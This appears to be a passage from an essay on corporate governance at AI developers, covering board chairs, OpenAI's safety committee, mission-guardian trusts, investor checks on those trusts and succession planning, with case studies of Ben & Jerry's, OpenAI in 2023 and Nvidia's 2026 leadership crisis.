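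Separating the roles of chair and chief executive also means little if the chair is the chief executive's ally. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, its chair was Greg Brockman, who left with him. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister and the company's president, though its lead independent director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, can do some of an independent chair's work. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk chair their own boards.

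An independent chair mainly weakens the chief executive's control over what the board hears. The chair can ask the head of safety to speak to the directors alone, and can schedule a discussion of the chief executive without telling him first. OpenAI's directors had to hold such discussions in secret in 2023. An independent chair cannot do much about a founder's votes, or about employees and investors who would follow the chief executive out.

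### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model without removing the chief executive. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on this power when they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in 2025. According to Fried and Reiter, the committee's chair must be a director of the OpenAI Foundation who does not sit on the business's board, and the attorneys general can in principle intervene if the committee neglects its duties.

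On questions of safety and security, the business's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' returns. The attorneys general defined those questions to include every decision the committee makes, so a director who helps carry out a halt ordered by the committee cannot be liable to investors for the lost revenue. Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against profits and other interests even on questions of safety.

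A veto is easier to use than the power to dismiss. Dismissal was the only strong power OpenAI's directors had in 2023, and using it nearly destroyed the company. A delay of three weeks gives employees little reason to resign and gives Microsoft little reason to hire them. The chair testified that he had formally asked for two delays, which suggests that the committee does use its influence, though nobody outside knows what the delays concerned.

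The veto limits what the leader can do without making the leader easier to remove. The committee can stop a release but cannot make the company spend more on safety research. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board. The committee can act only on problems it hears about, so it relies on the reporting channels and whistleblower protections that weaken the leader's control of information.

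Drug companies have a stronger version of this check. In many large trials, an independent committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing and can recommend stopping the trial. The company does not see these results, so it cannot distort them. An AI developer could not hide a model from its own engineers, but it could send raw test results to the committee and management at the same time.

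### How guardians can defeat their own purpose

A mission guardian combines several of these powers in one body. Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. A company can tie directors' bonuses to profits but not to benefiting humanity, and guardians who choose their own successors answer to no one. They may therefore harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

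Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to a board on which it filled two seats and the other nine directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the brand and its social mission, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finances. The arrangement worked without public conflict for two decades. By the board's account, its objection stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

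In July 2021 the board decided to end sales in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law barred the licensee from refusing to sell in a place because of its location, so the company could not leave the territories without also leaving Israel. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added a line to the announcement against the board's wishes, saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under another arrangement. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, though the company had also just published disappointing results.

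In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued twice. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

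Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI in 2023. Its directors put investors' whole stake at risk, Altman kept his job, and most of the directors and several researchers who cared most about safety left. The two cases are their main evidence, and Fried disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Both cases are weaker than they first appear. If Ben & Jerry's board had done nothing, the licensee would have kept selling ice cream under a renewable contract. The board's action turned that contract into a permanent right, which was a setback but hardly a reversal. If OpenAI's board had done nothing, Altman would have stayed, as he did anyway. By acting, the directors lost their own seats and perhaps some of the staff. Fried and Reiter list Mira Murati among the safety-minded researchers who left, but she had described her concerns about Altman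 as managerial and had worked to bring him back.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's, describing a company whose structure exposed its mission to a parent that nobody could check. The facts partly support this. The guardians did not control the chief executive, the website or the money, so Unilever could undo their decision by selling the Israeli business. On this reading, they failed because they had too little power. That explanation does not work for OpenAI, where the directors had complete legal control but lost because they lacked the loyalty of the staff, which no charter can give.

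Fried and Reiter's sample is also tiny. It includes only three companies where guardians with a mission at odds with profit could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which a trust and a foundation have controlled successfully for decades, because the trust needs the company's profits to pay for a school and the foundation needs them to pay for research. The distinction is fair, and it suggests that guardians cause less trouble when they share investors' interest in profit. But such guardians would have little reason to stop a profitable and dangerous model.

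Their most troubling point for safety is that if only one or two developers have guardians, competitors can take up whatever the guardians turn down. A guardian who blocks a model for a year may protect nobody, unless the delay allows time for better safeguards or prompts rivals and governments to act.

When a guardian works, it takes the choice of directors away from investors, which protects a careful leader from them. It can also supply the votes to dismiss a careless leader. It does not reduce a company's dependence on key people, the problem that defeated OpenAI's guardians.

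### Whether investors should be able to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's original design, in which a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust, a power they call a kill switch. They expect investors to use it only against plainly unreasonable guardians, because investors would not want to be seen firing people who were protecting humanity from a real danger. They think the threat would be enough to keep guardians sensible. If investors strongly opposed a plan, Fried told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off."

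*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes almost the same prediction and treats it as the flaw. Guardians exist to resist investors when safety is expensive, but if they back off whenever investors object strongly, they will resist only when little money is at stake. Fried and Reiter partly agree, acknowledging that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

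The main point of disagreement is whether investors can recognise a real danger. If guardians block twenty models that each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, they prevent one catastrophe on average, but investors see twenty expensive delays and no accidents. The guardians look unreasonable every time unless a rival releases a similar model and something goes wrong. Investors would judge them more fairly if the company published the test results behind each decision, though the most alarming results are often dangerous to publish.

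Fried and Reiter made their case for an investor check before Anthropic's listing, which appears to have put the power to switch off the guardian partly in the founders' hands. Their case does not carry over to founders, because investors have a reason to use that power when a guardian's foolish decisions lose them money, but founders may also have a reason to use it when a guardian is right to remove them.

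State officials could remove bad guardians, and they don't share investors' interest in profit. OpenAI's Foundation answers to two attorneys general, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the staff or the political strength to act. Anthropic's trust has no comparable supervisor.

Another possibility is to let investors remove directors gradually. OpenAI's charter allows holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation to remove up to a third of the business's directors in any twelve months. This power has little force, because the Foundation appoints the replacements. If votes followed ownership, Microsoft alone held enough of those shares in October 2025 to block a removal.

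A slow but effective check would also let investors choose the replacements. If they could replace one of Anthropic's five trustees each year, they would need three years to change the majority. They could correct a trust that repeatedly made bad decisions, but they could not rescue a particular model, which would be obsolete by then. The drawback is that a reckless trust would also have three years, and Ben & Jerry's board did most of its damage to Unilever within a year.

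## Succession planning and the evidence from leaders' departures

Trusts, sunsets and safety committees can give someone the power to dismiss a leader, but they don't make the leader easier to replace. A board that expects to lose a lot when its chief executive leaves will tolerate more misconduct to keep him. Suppose the directors think a successor would add 5 to the company's value, but the transition would reduce it by 20 through lost staff, money and partners. They will tolerate misconduct until it reduces the company's value by more than 15. If good preparation cut the transition loss to 8, they would tolerate it only up to 3. Succession planning tries to reduce this expected loss, and with it the leader's bargaining power.

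### What companies lose when a leader is suddenly absent

Dismissals are a poor guide to this loss because boards usually dismiss chief executives when the company is already in trouble. Economists have instead studied illnesses and deaths, which happen to leaders of both successful and struggling companies.

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched Danish hospital records to the accounts of thousands of companies, most of them small or medium-sized. A company's performance suffered when its chief executive was in hospital, but not when other senior executives were. The effect was larger at growing companies, at family-controlled ones and in industries that rely on highly skilled staff. They concluded that companies gain from having a contingency plan.

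Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied young Norwegian companies whose founders had died. Several years after the deaths, the companies' sales were about half those of similar startups, or lower, and more of them had closed. Many had few employees, so a company with thousands of staff would presumably lose a much smaller share of its business if its founder died.

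For large companies, share prices give an estimate of how losing a leader affects the company's value. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth) examines how share prices reacted when chief executives of US companies died in office. Prices tended to fall if the chief executive was young or new to the job, and to rise if he was old and had held it for many years. A rise means investors thought the company was better off without him, although the board had kept him.

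These studies of leaders' illness and death probably understate what an AI developer would lose by dismissing its leader, because a dismissed leader can recruit colleagues for a rival, as Sam Altman was free to do in 2023. But illness and death usually come without warning, while a board considering a dismissal has time to prepare, which could reduce the loss.

### Why boards rarely dismiss chief executives

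Large US companies dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives each year. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) estimates how much boards must think a dismissal costs to explain that rate. In its model, the board starts with a guess about the chief executive's ability and revises it each year as profits come in. It dismisses the chief executive once a newcomer looks better by more than the cost of the change. To match the real rate, the average board has to behave as if a dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million.

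Some of the cost that boards attach to dismissing a chief executive is real, such as severance pay, the search for a successor and months of confusion. Taylor attributes most of it to entrenchment, meaning that directors avoid dismissals for reasons unrelated to shareholders' interests, such as friendship or dislike of conflict. In his model, companies would be worth about 3% more if boards stopped acting as if this cost existed.

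Taylor's estimate depends on counting dismissals correctly, and companies often describe them as retirements. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated that between 38% and 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had been doing well. If they are right, boards dismiss chief executives more often than the 2% rate suggests, and Taylor's figure is too high. A board would also look entrenched in the model if it kept a chief executive because it knew something good about him that profits didn't show.

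The proportions were probably reversed at OpenAI in 2023, because friendship did not stop the directors from dismissing Altman and the collapse they feared would have been a real loss.

### Eleven days at Nvidia

Jensen Huang had led Nvidia, the dominant maker of the chips that train and run AI models, since he co-founded it in 1993. He owned less than 4% of the shares, and each share carries one vote, so he had no voting control. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned as chief executive and director. He had admitted to an affair after press reports about his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. Varghese reports in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that China denied the allegations.

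Nvidia's board made Colette Kress interim chief executive while she remained finance chief, appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair, and began looking for a permanent successor. Nvidia had no known succession plan, according to AFP's *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026). A day later the directors were still choosing a recruitment firm and had not formally engaged any candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026).

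John Coffee, a corporate governance expert at Columbia Law School, told Cameron (2026), in *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*, that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two". If so, Huang made himself hard to replace, as Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts, without spending any of the company's money. But Coffee was guessing at his motive. Huang had dozens of executives reporting directly to him, which also spreads information quickly and gives the board many candidates. Traders on prediction markets favoured one of them, Ian Buck, who runs the data-centre business. Kress was in a weaker position than her title suggested. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang had called her a "deer in the headlights" at a meeting that summer.

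On 17 November Huang said he was willing to return. The same day, Jones told investors that the directors had unanimously accepted his resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. More than 200,000 people, including Elon Musk, then signed a letter calling for his return, and President Trump said Nvidia should rehire him. On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to rehire him.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia's share price |
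|---|---|---|
| October | Record high | $239.24 |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | $166.19 at the close, down 4.3% that day |
| 20 November | Last trading day before his return | About $125.50 |
| 23 November | Huang returns | $164.50 at the close, up 31% that day |

*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) gives the record high, and *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (Mawson, 2026) gives the price on the day Huang resigned. The last two prices follow from the closing figures in a report on his return by 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

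Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treated the jump as a measure of Huang's worth to shareholders. The jump probably overstates his worth, because on 23 November investors learned both that Huang was back and that the government stood behind Nvidia. Since his resignation, they had also been absorbing news of congressional inquiries and a criminal investigation into a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. The 4.3% fall on the day he resigned probably understates his worth, because the shares had already dropped in anticipation. But even a tenth of $1 trillion would be 500 times the cost that Taylor's average board seems to expect.

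The dependence extended well beyond Nvidia's shareholders. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose 22% on the day of the return, and the computer maker Dell rose 21%. So the directors faced pressure from much of the technology industry and from the White House. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". Nvidia confirmed that it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", but it didn't name the officials or disclose what they had told the directors. A government that favours a leader can thus protect him much as investors do.

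The board may have corrected a mistake. It had reason to worry about national security, and the government was better placed than the directors to judge that risk. The board also said that several meetings with Huang had resolved its concerns about his candour. Yet the chair had ruled out his return only six days earlier. The publicly known changes in that time were a steep fall in the share price, a growing campaign and the government's assurance. Technology analyst Dan Ives said in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) that the board knew it had "no choice".

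The timing of Huang's return matters most for safety, because the board took him back before a committee of independent directors had finished investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The board did add some checks. Jones remains chair, a new committee of independent directors oversees national security and export controls, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee. These may limit what Huang does, but he now knows how the board behaves when it has to run the company without him.

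### An interim chief who had not agreed to the whole job

In 2023 OpenAI's directors chose Mira Murati as interim chief executive, but they did not prepare her or line up anyone to follow her. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, summarizes the account in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people. According to the summary, the directors believed that Murati already handled much of the daily work and could keep the company going, and that its reputation would attract a good permanent successor. They told her about the appointment by video the evening before the announcement. She accepted and said she was confident that she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft.

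At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out a question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Ilya Sutskever said he could not give details. The directors had judged correctly that Murati could run OpenAI, but they had not made sure she was willing to defend the dismissal. Within days she signed the staff letter against it.

Kress also took over at short notice, but she gave no public sign of working for Huang's return, and Nvidia published its results on schedule. Her conduct may explain why Nvidia's directors held out for eleven days and kept their seats. An interim chief who does the job properly gives a board time, but neither board had a permanent successor whom investors already trusted, so neither could use that time well.

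### How easily staff can leave together

A board's fear of losing its staff depends on how much departing employees can take with them. In late 2020, for example, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic. They had concluded that training models would keep getting more expensive and that the chance to start an independent company would not last.

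Hao reports that about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, left the company. When OpenAI began work on GPT-4, most of the people who had built the software for training GPT-3 were at Anthropic, so Greg Brockman had to develop a new training platform. OpenAI still had its computers, models and contract with Microsoft, but it had lost many of the people who knew how to use the computers to train the next model.

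OpenAI recovered after the group that founded Anthropic left. In autumn 2022, OpenAI's managers heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Rather than wait for GPT-4, they combined an existing model with a new interface and launched ChatGPT after about two weeks' work. By Hao's account, Anthropic had no plans to release a product soon. A group that leaves over safety can therefore increase the pressure on its former company just by becoming a competitor.

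In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the startup Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Inflection survived as a company but gave up trying to build the most capable models, a greater loss than the setback OpenAI suffered when it lost a third of one important team. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to guess whether they would lose part of a team or most of the company's staff.

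Companies have few legal means of stopping leaders from leaving for a competitor. California, where most US laboratories are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements.

### What a working plan contains

The most basic part of a succession plan is an emergency successor who has already agreed to serve. McDonald's had one in April 2004, when its chief executive, Jim Cantalupo, died of a heart attack. The board appointed Charlie Bell, the chief operating officer, the same day. When Bell resigned that November because he had cancer, the board again had a replacement ready.

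Succession is easier to plan for a leader's illness or death than for a dismissal, because after a death everyone wants the successor to do well. A deputy who would take over after a heart attack might refuse after a dismissal, or accept and then work for the old leader's return. A board needs to know in advance how its deputies would respond, but a director who asks reveals the plan to dismiss the leader. One solution is to ask every senior deputy the same questions every year, so that asking reveals nothing.

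Where the chief executive has the final say on releases, as at OpenAI, the succession plan should also specify who has it during a leadership transition. An interim chief executive has a strong incentive in the first week to show customers and investors that nothing has changed, and launching a model on time is an obvious way to do that. The plan could leave decisions about the most dangerous models to the safety committee until a permanent leader takes over.

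The directors also have to know the deputies. Tim Cook ran Apple during Steve Jobs's medical leaves in 2004, 2009 and 2011, so the board had watched him do the job before appointing him permanently. Cameron notes that Apple was worth around $350 billion when Cook took over and close to $4.7 trillion when he stepped down in 2026. A company could give its board a similar test without waiting for an illness if the chief executive handed over full authority for a month every year. Banks often require employees in sensitive posts to take two weeks off in a row, partly because whoever covers for them may notice fraud. A deputy standing in for the chief executive would likewise see reports that normally go no further than the chief executive, which would weaken information control.

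Retention pay can reduce the threat of a mass departure, but it makes a chief executive more secure if it falls due when he leaves. Suppose a company promises $5 million to each of 100 researchers it wants to keep. If the money is due when the chief executive leaves, dismissing him costs $500 million immediately. If the company instead pays the same sum on a fixed date to everyone who is still there, dismissing him does not increase the cost. Employee share sales should not depend on who is in charge either. If the sale that Altman's dismissal put in doubt had been guaranteed to go ahead under any chief executive, OpenAI's employees would have had one less reason to want him back.

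Contracts with partners should likewise survive a change of leader. Investment funds commonly accept *key-person clauses*, which let investors stop putting in money if a named manager leaves. An AI developer that accepted such a clause from its computing supplier would give that supplier a say in who runs the company. The developer could also ask the supplier not to recruit its staff in large numbers for a year after a change of leader. Such a promise would have made it much harder for Microsoft to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023. But competition authorities treat many agreements not to hire as illegal, so the promise would have to be a narrow part of a genuine partnership.

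These measures reduce dependence on one person but do not end it. If researchers joined because they trust that person's judgement about AI, a bonus will not persuade all of them to trust a successor, but working with the successor might.

### What the rules require and what companies disclose

Stock exchange listing rules require little succession planning. The New York Stock Exchange requires each listed company to publish governance guidelines that cover management succession, including what happens in an emergency or when the chief executive retires. These guidelines need only contain policies and principles, so a company can comply without having identified a successor. Nasdaq, where Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic trade, has no equivalent rule. Britain's governance code requires listed companies to maintain effective succession plans or explain why they don't.

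The US Securities and Exchange Commission focuses on disclosure to investors. A company must report the departure of its chief executive within four business days, and its filings must describe the main risks to its business. In 2009 the commission's staff decided that companies could no longer routinely leave shareholder proposals about succession planning off the ballot. Such proposals have little effect where a founder controls the vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek have no listed shares, so the exchange rules don't apply to them.

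Risk warnings show that companies know about the problem. Meta has told investors that losing Zuckerberg could harm the business, and that he takes part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational flying. Nolan reported that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page prospectus to risks, and she included Dario Amodei's reputation among the five that stood out. A reputational risk can grow while a leader stays, and a board with no successor ready can do little about it. The rule that ends the founders' special votes once most of them have left determines who will control the votes, but not who would run the company.

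Companies seldom publish the names in their succession plans, for good reasons, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a plan exists until a leader leaves. Nvidia's shareholders found this on 12 November.

### Rivalry, and leaders who control the plan

Naming a successor can cause conflict among senior executives. When General Electric chose Jeffrey Immelt to succeed Jack Welch in November 2000, the two executives he had beaten, Robert Nardelli and James McNerney, left within about two weeks to run Home Depot and 3M. General Electric had other managers to promote, but an AI laboratory might lose more, since a disappointed research chief could leave with part of the team, as Dario Amodei did when he left OpenAI in 2020, though for other reasons. An impatient heir may also compete with the chief executive for the staff's loyalty.

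The board can limit this by naming only an emergency successor, who would serve for a few months with no promise of the permanent job. It is easier to accept someone else as a stand-in than as the next leader. The board can also keep the choice private, but only if the chief executive, who usually sits on the board, does not disclose it.

The more serious objection is that leaders may control the plan. The chief executive decides who gets the important jobs, who presents to the board and who appears to have failed. At Disney, Bob Iger postponed his retirement several times, and Tom Staggs, his widely expected successor, left in 2016. Bob Chapek took over in 2020, while Iger stayed on as executive chairman for almost two years. In November 2022 the board dismissed Chapek and brought Iger back. Chapek may just have been the wrong choice, but leaders who benefit when their successors fail should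 not be responsible for preparing them.

Independent directors should therefore be responsible for the plan, meet the deputies without the chief executive present and choose the emergency successor themselves. Boards often give this work to the committee that nominates directors. At Anthropic that committee includes Daniela Amodei, who would be helping to plan her brother's replacement as chief executive.

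When a founder controls the votes, a good succession plan mainly covers death, illness and voluntary departure. Preparation matters more at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards could legally dismiss the chief executive and would then have to deal with the consequences.

Succession planning also makes a careful leader easier to dismiss. Suppose a chief executive holds back a profitable model, and the directors are losing patience. If they have a capable deputy, loyal staff and contracts that survive a change of leader, they can replace him within a week. Without these, they might have to accept the delay. So a developer should prepare for its leader's departure only if it also trusts the people who would decide on it, and the plan should test whether the successor would have held the model back too.
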